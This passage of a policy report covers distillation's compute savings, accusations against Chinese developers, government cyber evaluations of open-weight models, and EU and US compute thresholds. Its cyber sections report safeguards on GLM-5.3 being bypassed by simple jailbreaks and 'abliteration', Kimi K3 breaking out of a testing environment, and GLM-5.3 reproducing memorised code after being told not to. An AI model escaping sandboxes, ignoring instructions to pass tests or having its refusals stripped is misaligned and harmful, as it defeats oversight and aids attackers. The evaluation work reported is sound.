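### Savings across a wider range of skills

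A few mathematics and science benchmarks can't show how much distillation reduces the compute needed for a general model. Epoch AI has two more pieces of evidence but considers both weak.

Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with one-sixth of the training tokens. Because the models are the same size, it also used one-sixth of the FLOP. The Allen Institute used distillation, as CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes, but it also improved other parts of the training. Distillation therefore reduced the compute needed by at most a factor of six.

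The other evidence comes from OpenAI's "mini" models. Judging by their speed, they probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. But the mini models are clearly worse on some benchmarks, especially those that require a lot of factual knowledge.

From this, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut compute several-fold across a broad range of skills, but probably not tenfold. It would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same breadth. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, calls the benefits "very jagged". A developer can gain a lot from a little data on a skill for which it has no training pipeline, but little elsewhere. He also argues, as Epoch AI reports, that reasoning across many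 kinds of task requires large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error. A company that distils still has to build the practice environments and pay for that training.

The student model's size and training also limit what it can gain from distillation. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, writes in its issue brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that the result depends partly on how many outputs the student's developer obtains and partly on how much compute the developer has for training.

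### The accusations against Chinese developers

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Toner's (2026) testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee. MiniMax collected roughly 13 million of them and focused on programming agents, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. In September Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, including 151 million by Alibaba, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

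Epoch AI converts such numbers into tokens using Lambert's assumption of 10,000 tokens per exchange. MiniMax's share would then be at least 100 billion tokens, 25 times as much as DeepSeek used for the Qwen models. Lambert thinks this much data could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training. On the same assumption, Alibaba collected 1.5 trillion tokens. A teacher with 100 billion active parameters would need about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to generate that many, or 3% of the EU threshold. Even if a regulator counted all of this compute toward the total for the model trained on the tokens, it would rarely push that model over the threshold.

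Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware, November 2026). China's embassy called the accusations against Moonshot "entirely unfounded", according to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a survey for investors.

Outsiders can't check Anthropic's account records, and the company has a stake in the conclusion, since it publicly argues for tighter export controls on chips and for action against distillation. It attributes how close Chinese models are to American ones to talent, loopholes in those controls, and distillation. Some Chinese models have identified themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, and comparisons of unusually frequent words suggest that DeepSeek switched from OpenAI's outputs to Google's as training data. This independent evidence is weak,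 because a model can also pick up such traits from ordinary web pages, which now contain many AI-written answers. Epoch AI has heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on data from DeepSeek's models.

Some of the copying quite likely happened, given the volumes Anthropic describes. The more important question is how much it contributed, and Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to answer it before they restrict models. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* argues that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and that Chinese developers have published real innovations. Methods such as K2's sparse design and Muon affect compute in ways that have nothing to do with Claude.

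### Whether efficiency makes up for less compute

After DeepSeek's success, many people concluded that clever methods can replace compute. Epoch AI tests this by asking whether a method helps developers with little compute more than those with ten times as much. If it helps both equally, the tenfold gap remains.

New inventions don't obviously favour smaller companies. A shortage of chips encourages these companies to take risks on efficient designs, but large developers can run more experiments and pay higher salaries, and Google and OpenAI produced the modern Transformer and the first reasoning models. Barnett's catalogue offers some support for the smaller companies. About half of its 36 innovations would have been possible even if compute had been capped at the amount OpenAI used for GPT-2 in 2019. That figure leaves out failed experiments and later tests at scale, so it understates the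 compute the research needed. And of the 17 innovations Barnett traced in DeepSeek's V3, the company had developed only five itself. The other twelve came from elsewhere, and any American company can now adopt DeepSeek's five.

Copying a competitor's methods helps developers who are behind, but it takes time. After DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, an academic team built a similar system within seven months from the few details then public. By Epoch AI's estimates, the team's system used about half the compute, and it scored 80% on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. A company that understood a rival's method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months for its own training run, while the rival made further progress.

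Distillation is the one method that clearly favours the follower, since the leader has no stronger model to learn from. Large developers do distil their own big models into small ones, so they get some of the benefit too. They can also withhold their best models or sell them only to selected customers. Overall, Epoch AI judges that developers with a tenth of the compute probably can't make up the whole difference, though it doesn't rule this out.

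Data for one pair of models fit that judgement. Epoch AI's dataset on American and Chinese models estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was trained with 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP and GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10^25, about 16 times as much, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. K2 Thinking came out three months after GPT-5 and scored five points lower, which is about four months of progress at the frontier's recent pace, so Moonshot was about seven months behind.

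Models below a fixed threshold can become more capable even if their developers don't catch up with the leaders. If every developer becomes three times as efficient, the leaders keep their lead, but the best model that anyone can train with 10^25 FLOP still improves. Distillation adds to this improvement only while someone else trains stronger models, usually with more compute.

### The Institute for Progress estimate

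The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has estimated how much of America's compute advantage Chinese developers recover through distillation. ChinaTalk describes three steps:

1. Leading American developers have about 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese ones, including what the Chinese companies rent abroad.
2. Given how capability has risen with compute in the past, that advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months.
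3. Distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months, an estimate that IFP calibrated on the scarce evidence available, such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1 and Qwen.

That leaves a lead of about 6.5 months, close to what most comparisons find. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* equates the effect with giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. This follows if capability grows with the logarithm of compute, because a 4-fold gap is half of a 16-fold gap on a logarithmic scale.

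One can check the second step with figures from other sources. If A is the compute advantage and g is the yearly growth of the frontier's compute multiplied by its yearly efficiency gain, then

lead in months = 12 × ln A / ln g

The compute of the largest training runs grows about 4.6-fold a year in Epoch AI's central scenario. With a threefold yearly efficiency gain, g is 13.8 and the lead is 12.7 months, almost exactly IFP's figure. With a sixfold gain, g is 27.6 and the lead is 10 months. The observed gap of 6.5 months would then leave 3.5 months to explain instead of 6.2, so the share attributed to distillation depends heavily on the estimate of yearly efficiency gains.

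The third step has weaker support. DeepSeek had unlimited access to its own teacher, and the students were small models tested mainly on mathematics and science. A rival that buys answers through thousands of accounts may gain much less from distillation than those students did, or may gain more with hundreds of times as many examples. The estimate also doesn't allow for anything else that helps Chinese developers, since distillation's 6.5 months and the remaining gap add up to the full 13 months. ChinaTalk itself mentions that followers also benefit because specialised datasets and practice environments become much cheaper a few months after the leaders buy them.

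IFP's figures have also shifted. In August, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) put the American compute advantage at about 10-fold and the lead at about 8 months. It added that countering distillation could extend the lead by about 7 months, "per a US industry estimate", though American AI companies have a stake in that estimate. Saif Khan, a co-author, later told Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation. His statement agrees with IFP's result but is not independent of it.

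The companies' countermeasures may provide a better test. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect users who collect outputs for training. Anthropic says early evidence shows that distillers are obtaining 90% to 99% less data, though it expects them to find ways around the new safeguards. ChinaTalk explains that programming is harder to protect because customers can still see the edits and commands an agent makes on their computers. A competitor can train on those and check the resulting code by running it.

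If IFP is right and the safeguards hold, the gap should widen towards 13 months. Tom's Hardware reported in November 2026 that the gap, then three to six months, may grow to as much as nine. But the US government had also tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and Z.ai had reportedly delayed releases because it lacked chips, so either the safeguards or the rental rules could explain a wider gap.

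## Cyber and biology tests of models below the thresholds

Kimi K2 Thinking scores at least as high as Claude Opus 4 on Epoch AI's index, but lower on two benchmarks of hacking skill. General benchmarks are therefore a poor guide to whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, and the dangers that the frontier-model laws address, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, need separate tests.

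### Cyber tests of 2025 models

The scores below are percentages of tasks solved, and come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that evaluates AI models. CVE-Bench tests whether a model can exploit known software vulnerabilities. Cybench consists of problems from capture-the-flag contests, in which contestants break into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text.

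| Model | Training compute | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | below 10^25 | 26.7 | 16.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | below 10^25 | 36.0 | 35.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | below 10^25 | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| gpt-oss | below 10^25 | 42.2 | 49.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | below 10^25 | 50.5 | 40.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | very probably above 10^25 | 66.7 | 46.9 |
| GPT-5 | very probably above 10^25 | 65.6 | 73.5 |

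In the same evaluation, the models below the EU threshold nearly matched GPT-5 on exam questions but not on hacking. K2 Thinking came within about three points of GPT-5 on the science benchmark GPQA and slightly outscored it on one of two mathematics tests, but it was more than 33 points behind on the hacking benchmark Cybench.

These models were improving quickly, though. DeepSeek's V3.1, released in August 2025, scored more than twice as high on Cybench as R1, released that January, and both started from the same pretrained base. V3.1's training compute was still far below 10^25 FLOP, so a compute threshold would not have detected the improvement.

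### The 2026 models and their thresholds

The main cyber evaluations of 2026 cover four open-weight models, of which only one is clearly above the European threshold and none is clearly above the US state threshold.

| Model | EU threshold (10^25) | US state threshold (10^26) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | very close, more likely above than below | below |
| GLM-5.2 | probably close or below | very probably below |
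| GLM-5.3 | unknown | very probably below |
| Kimi K3 | very probably above | very probably below |

Z.ai announced that GLM-5.3, the newest of the four, "uses the same base model as GLM-5.2" and that every gain comes from post-training, as quoted in Noze's *GLM-5.3: new post-training and cyber benchmarks* (2026). If GLM-5 also uses that base, the added post-training could have pushed GLM-5.3 past the EU threshold, but reaching 10^26 would require nearly fourteen times as much compute as the pretraining.

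Evaluators have mostly chosen each developer's largest model, so there is less evidence about models that are clearly below 10^25, such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

### GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first analysis of how far open-weight models trail in hacking. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro on a set of short tasks and a long simulated attack.

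The 70 short tasks covered areas such as web attacks, cryptography and working out what a compiled program does. AISI sorted them by the experience a person would need, from 18 tasks for people with a technical background but little security knowledge to eight for experts with at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four difficulty levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

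The long attack takes place on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A complete attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 stalled at about step 11, roughly where Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, had stopped. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and wasn't a leading cyber model even then, so V4-Pro is more than seven months behind the leading models on this test.

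AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It gives the simulated attacks less weight because it has only a few, and it can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a security skill or because it loses track of a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so they probably look slightly weaker than they are.

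The open models were cheaper to run. At advertised prices, one full-length attempt on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with V4-Pro, though more attempts don't help with a step the model can't do at all.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used different tests and also found that the model's overall cyber capability is close to that of Opus 4.6. CAISI estimated this with the same kind of statistical method as Epoch AI's index.

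A lag of four months can mean a large difference in skill, because the leading models improved so much in that time. AISI calls the gains of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, among the largest it has seen. CAISI measured the difference with ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to write the most powerful attack it can using that flaw. The score is the share of 16 milestones the model reaches across all the vulnerabilities, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code on the victim's computer. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%.

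V4-Pro looks weaker in CAISI's tests than in AISI's. CAISI estimated from a sample that V4-Pro would score 32% on a set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag problems, level with the small GPT-5.4 mini and well below Opus 4.6 (46%) and GPT-5.5 (71%). CAISI also found V4-Pro about eight months behind the frontier overall, whereas on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish, it was level with models two months old.

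### Kimi K3

AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together and published the results on 23 July 2026, a week after its launch and a few days before Moonshot was due to release the parameters. They could run only a limited set of tests because of how K3 was hosted. To measure the American models' maximum capabilities, they switched off those models' external filters, which normally block dangerous requests.

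On ExploitBench, K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI earlier measured 21.4% for GLM-5.2, so scores vary somewhat between evaluations. The models differ more sharply at the top milestone, running arbitrary code. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) report that K3 did not reach it on any of the 41 vulnerabilities, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20.

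In the simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. It completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access to the network. A real network might be harder to attack, since the simulated one has no defenders, sets off no alarms and was built with a route to the goal.

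Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that K3 also broke out of one of AISI's testing environments but did not try to attack other companies' websites.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but withheld the parameters for two weeks of safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). An AI governance researcher told Baptista and Chen that Z.ai may be the first Chinese developer to publicly justify such a delay on safety grounds.

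Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in September and compared it with Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits for the V8 vulnerabilities in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410, a difference well within chance, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). On another Anthropic benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4% of 100 tasks, which GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had never done. Working with human researchers, it also found several previously unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read any file on a visitor's computer.

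Anthropic is a competitor, so its results need support from elsewhere. Several other evaluators have provided some:

- Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code was more than double its predecessor's, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).
- The security research firm Irregular ran 13 attack scenarios with many stages, and GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. GLM-5.2 had solved none of the challenges in Irregular's earlier tests of this kind, described in Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.
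- CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and estimated that it trails the leading US systems by about four months, The Straits Times reports.

Some of GLM-5.3's success in finding vulnerabilities in Irregular's evaluation may come from remembering the code. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in separate tests, the model repeatedly reproduced program code from memory after Irregular had told it not to. This is less of a problem for the multi-stage attacks, where a model has to respond to what it finds on the network.

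In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated a longer lag, with open-weight models six to seven months behind on cyber tasks and GLM-5.3 the strongest of them. AISI's estimates for GLM-5.2 varied between four and seven months depending on the length of the tasks, so the choice of tests could easily explain the disagreement. By any of these estimates, GLM-5.3 still trails the best models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in Irregular's tests, though these were not identical to the scenarios GLM-5.3 was given.

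GLM-5.3 seems to be better at hacking than K3, although K3's pretraining probably took about three times as much compute. If K3 built complete exploits as often as GLM-5.3 did in Anthropic's tests, it would have about a 0.5% chance of failing on all 41 vulnerabilities. The evaluations had different set-ups, so this is only a rough guide, but CAISI also ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models. The EU presumes that K3 poses systemic risk because of its training compute, but that presumption may not cover GLM-5.3.

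### Safeguards against cyber misuse

A model with dangerous skills can still refuse to use them, but GLM-5.2's refusals seem to depend more on how malicious a request sounds than on what the model is doing. It refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests CAISI gave it, and publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) tended to make its answers less detailed. But it never refused to build an exploit in the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI used to test this, even over as many as 300 messages.

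Other evaluators also met little resistance from the models. V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's short tasks, but AISI got around this by asking again. K3's safeguards did not stop it from developing exploits, and GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's attack tasks. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques did not work against Claude models with their safeguards on.

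Stronger refusals would help only to a degree, because anyone who has a model's parameters can alter the model to refuse less. Anthropic did this to GLM-5.3 using "abliteration", which weakens a model's tendency to refuse, and the altered model could still do most of its normal work. Filters and account bans, which developers of closed models rely on, work only while the developer controls access.

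### Biology

No independent body appears to have published a test of virology or weapons-related knowledge for any 2026 model from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or Z.ai. AISI's study and the joint assessment of K3 cover only cyber. CAISI's evaluation of V4-Pro includes general science questions but nothing aimed at biological weapons.

The closest thing to a test of biological capability is CAISI's test of GLM-5.2's refusals. CAISI put a private set of sensitive biological questions to GLM-5.2 and several other models, then graded whether each model complied and how much relevant detail it gave. GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the test measures how cautious a model is, not how dangerous it is. A model that confidently gives instructions would do badly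 whether or not the instructions were useful.

General science scores don't measure how well a model can plan or repair a laboratory procedure. GLM-5.2 got 91.4% on GPQA Diamond in CAISI's tests, close to Mythos Preview's 92.9%, but that benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the leading models now outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory procedures and at troubleshooting in the laboratory. The same report estimates that open models are generally four to eight months behind closed ones, so some open-weight models may have reached that level too.

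That is only a guess, and AISI warns against using its cyber results to draw conclusions about other capabilities. Models trained with little compute have tended to do poorly on factual questions, which might limit them in biology because it depends on obscure facts, but an attacker could give the model access to the scientific literature. The evidence doesn't establish whether there is a lag in biology or how long it would be.

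### Whether a lag limits the danger

AISI describes the lag as time to prepare. In this argument, dangerous capabilities appear first in the largest models, whose developers keep the parameters private. Defenders can use those models to find and fix weaknesses before an open-weight model with the same skills becomes available. If so, a law that covers only the largest models would still give warning of each new danger, and models below the threshold would matter less because they come later.

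The events of 2026 partly support this. In April, Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3 appeared four months later, so the defenders had a head start.

It is less clear that the head start was long enough. A vulnerability remains dangerous until the software's developer has fixed it and users have installed the fix. Anthropic gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and another known flaw, and the model combined the two into a working exploit. This took 20 minutes of human attention, eight hours of computation and $20.40. Such an exploit doesn't work against an updated browser, but many people and companies update late.

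Defenders also can't know how long they have. In July, AISI cautioned that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat Mythos Preview's jump. K3 could not complete any exploits in the joint assessment that month, and GLM-5.3 was announced three weeks later.

The results also don't show that the dangerous skills depend on size. Anthropic has not published Mythos Preview's training compute, so nobody outside the company can say how much of its ability came from scale. GLM-5.3 overtook K3 through post-training on a smaller base model. A threshold might therefore catch the first model with a new skill because large developers tend to be first, rather than because the skill requires a large model. That tendency could change.

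The opposing argument is that a capability is as dangerous when an open-weight model acquires it as it was when the leading model had it. In cyber, at least one lagging model has reached a level that a leading developer treated as high risk. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, call Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits one of Anthropic's main reasons for not releasing it generally. GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, is about as good at this on the ExploitBench comparison.

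This argument is too strong for hacking, because a given hacking skill becomes less dangerous over time if better models help defenders fix the vulnerabilities it exploits. Open-weight models can help too, since defenders can run them privately on their own systems. The argument is more persuasive for biology, because protecting a population against a new pathogen is not as simple as sending out a software update. A lag of a few months would help defenders much less there.

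A developer that discovers a problem with a closed model can withdraw it, restrict it or add filters. AISI notes that these options are permanently lost once people have downloaded an open model's weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) reports that Z.ai's two-week delay gave selected security partners time to evaluate GLM-5.3. The delay offered only temporary protection.

Criminals use models that are behind the frontier. A security consultant said in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that within days of GLM-5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to jailbreak. Ding and Anderson report that in October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. It isn't clear how much the model contributed, since people carried out such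 attacks long before it existed.

The lag could also grow because developers choose to limit their models or keep them private. According to Ding and Anderson, Moonshot and Tencent reduced the offensive abilities of their newest models, and Alibaba kept the parameters of its latest flagship Qwen private. These changes followed a Chinese government proposal to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, expects models' abilities in biology to become dangerous soon as well.

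Some evidence also supports the worry that models below a threshold reach the public untested. Z.ai published no cyber or safeguard results of its own for GLM-5.2, and CAISI's assessment came three weeks after the parameters were available. For GLM-5.3, Z.ai published cyber scores and arranged outside testing, so a developer may do this voluntarily. But many Chinese developers withhold the details of their internal safety tests, as Colville points out in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*. In biology, where a mistake could do the most harm, no outsider seems to have published a test of these models' knowledge, even after release.

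## How the law can reach capable models below the thresholds

The European Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk even if its training used far less than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 gives no official a similar power, and the New York and Illinois laws use the same definition of a frontier model. The three state laws therefore don't cover a capable model trained with less than 10^26 operations until lawmakers change that definition.

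### Designation by the Commission

A model can enter the systemic-risk class under either of two points in Article 51(1) of the *EU AI Act*. Point (a) covers models with high-impact capabilities, which a model is presumed to have if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Under point (b), the Commission can decide that a model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" those in point (a), according to an unofficial copy of the Act. It can do this on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, a formal warning from its scientific panel. The panel has 60 experts, according to Arab 48.

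The Commission has to consider the criteria in an annex to the Act. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute (or its cost, duration or energy use), and the kinds of input and output. The annex also covers benchmark results, the number of registered end-users, and reach among businesses, which the Commission presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. The annex has no rule for weighing the criteria, which can conflict. For example, DeepSeek-V3 has more parameters than Llama 3.1 405B and used nearly as many training tokens, but less than a tenth of the compute.

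How capable a model must be is also debatable. Point (a) refers to the most advanced models, which is a demanding comparison. Recital 111, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, instead refers to capabilities equivalent to "those captured by the set threshold". Llama 3.1 405B is above the threshold, so on that wording V3 would qualify easily, as would every scored model below 10^25 FLOP discussed so far. But a recital can only help interpret an article, not override it, so the Commission would probably have to show that a model is close to the current leaders.

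Read literally, the Act may not require a decision in such cases. Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission when its model meets the capability condition in point (a). The non-binding summary on the European Commission's *Article 52* page mentions both the compute threshold and high-impact capabilities as reasons to notify. On this reading, a provider whose efficient model matched the best ones would have to report it whatever its FLOP count. This duty is hard to enforce because the Act sets no test score that triggers it.

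The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new, detailed reasons, and can ask again six months after a refusal. The frontier has recently gained about seven points on Epoch AI's index every six months, so a provider could soon argue that its model is no longer among the most advanced.

As of December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have designated any model under the AI Act or published the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires. In August 2026, it designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act, the EU's online safety law. According to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026), it did so because the service had passed 45 million monthly users in the EU. That decision concerns illegal content and the protection of minors, not model capabilities.

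### Why designation tends to come late

In 2025 the European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said DeepSeek had shown that "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute", according to *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* by the law firm Pinsent Masons. He added that the AI Office can designate models based on their capabilities. The firm thought it highly likely that the Commission would consider designating an app as widely used as DeepSeek.

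The Commission had no chance to designate a DeepSeek model while DeepSeek was closest to the frontier. R1 was three points behind the leading model in January 2025, but the rules for general-purpose models only began to apply on 2 August. Five days later, OpenAI released GPT-5, which scores about eight points more than DeepSeek's best model at the time. Designating V3 or R1 today would be hard to justify, since many newer models are much stronger.

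GLM-5.3's hacking skills make it a better candidate for designation if Z.ai offers it on the EU market, though its general capabilities may fall short of those of the leading models. To impose duties before Z.ai released the parameters, the Commission would have had to gather and assess evidence and reach a decision within two weeks of the announcement. A later designation could still require Z.ai to evaluate the model and report incidents, but it couldn't recall the copies people had already downloaded.

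The 10^25 presumption very probably covers Kimi K3, so the Commission would need to designate it only if Moonshot could show that its training had used less compute than outsiders think, or if the threshold rose.

### How the thresholds can change

Article 51(3) obliges the Commission to update the threshold when technology or industry practice makes this necessary, as Pinsent Masons explains. It would do so by delegated act, which the European Parliament or the Council of member states can block. In its answers to common questions, the European Commission (2025) lists the threshold among the few parts of the Act it can amend without the full legislative procedure. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) calls 10^25 FLOP an initial figure and says the class of systemic-risk models may change over time.

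The Commission can also amend the criteria in Annex XIII by delegated act. It could, for example, add a benchmark score that would normally lead to designation, without changing the compute threshold. This would supplement the threshold with a measure of capability, as Regnier has called for.

Some of the preparatory research has been done. In October 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre released six studies by outside experts, which had informed the Commission's guidelines. One deals with training compute thresholds, and another proposes a way to identify high-impact capabilities. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) considers how widely people use a model. The studies don't necessarily reflect the Commission's position, so they don't show that it has chosen a new trigger.

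California's yearly review of its definitions can only produce recommendations to the legislature. Before SB 53 became law, an expert group appointed by Governor Newsom advised the state in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and recommends ways to replace both the metric and the number.

The same report names eight examples of frontier models as of March 2025, including DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and xAI's Grok 3. Only Grok 3 has a published estimate above 10^26 FLOP, so the statute California passed six months later probably excludes most of the models that the state's advisers called frontier models.

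### How many models the thresholds will cover

The case for raising the EU threshold is based on the number of models above it. Regnier mentioned "large numbers of models" that developers had probably trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Two forecasts from spring 2025 suggest how much that number could grow.

| Forecast | Threshold (FLOP) | Date | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | end of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 |
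| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | end of 2028 | 81 | 45–148 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | start of 2028 | 80 | – |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | start of 2030 | 235 | 61–528 |

The forecast by Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, has three steps:

1. Project the total compute used for AI, which grows about 4.1-fold a year in their central case.
2. Assign 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after.
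3. Divide that compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest took 90% of all training compute.

The result depends heavily on how much of a year's training compute goes to the largest run. At most two runs can be that size if the largest takes half the compute, but up to 20 can if it takes 5%. Under Kumar and Manning's assumptions, each of their ranges in the table has a 90% probability of containing the true number. Epoch AI's range for 2030 instead runs from its cautious scenario to its most expansive one.

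Neither forecast is a count of the models the law covers. Kumar and Manning include models that developers never offer in the EU, but leave out versions modified by other companies. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model because they share a pretraining run, so counting each release separately would give a higher number.

Both forecasts also assume that developers keep making their largest runs bigger, but that growth may have been slower than expected. Epoch AI's central projection was about ten models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, whereas its list from mid-2025 has two, and the compute figure for one of those is a speculative estimate. The leading developers no longer publish such figures, so outsiders can't tell whether the projection was wrong.

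The workload would still be considerable. If 165 models were above the threshold, the Commission's 36-person evaluation unit would have between four and five models per employee. The actual workload would be lighter, since one company often develops several models and developers withdraw old ones. Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either expand their capacity or adjust the threshold regularly.

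### Raising or lowering the EU threshold

Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would roughly halve the number of models above it by the end of 2028, based on Kumar and Manning's central figures. It would remove Llama 3.1 405B, which is now far behind the frontier and is covered only because its training run was large. But it would also remove Kimi K3, which scores almost 30 points higher on Epoch AI's index.

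Raising the threshold has political support. Pinsent Masons notes that it would fit the Commission's promise to cut red tape, at a time when the US government was attacking European regulation. The Commission could partly offset the loss of coverage by designating K3 and similar models individually. But it would need to designate many more models than under the current threshold, with a power it doesn't appear to have used yet.

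Lowering the threshold would bring in many other models. The Commission would have to set it at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to include DeepSeek-V3, and at about 2.5 × 10^24 to include DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In May 2025, Epoch AI counted at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP and 33 probably above 10^25. If the count falls evenly on a logarithmic scale between those two points, a threshold of 2.5 × 10^24 would have covered about 65 models, twice as many as the 10^25 threshold. With training efficiency improving threefold a year, developers could match the capabilities of today's 10^25 models below the lower threshold after about 15 months.

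Kumar and Manning also consider a moving threshold, set at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. It would cover a steady number of new models, with a median of 14 to 16 a year. But efficient models would be even more likely to escape it. Grok 3's estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP would put the threshold at 4.6 × 10^25, more than twice K3's probable compute, and any larger run would raise it further.

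### Compute as a first filter

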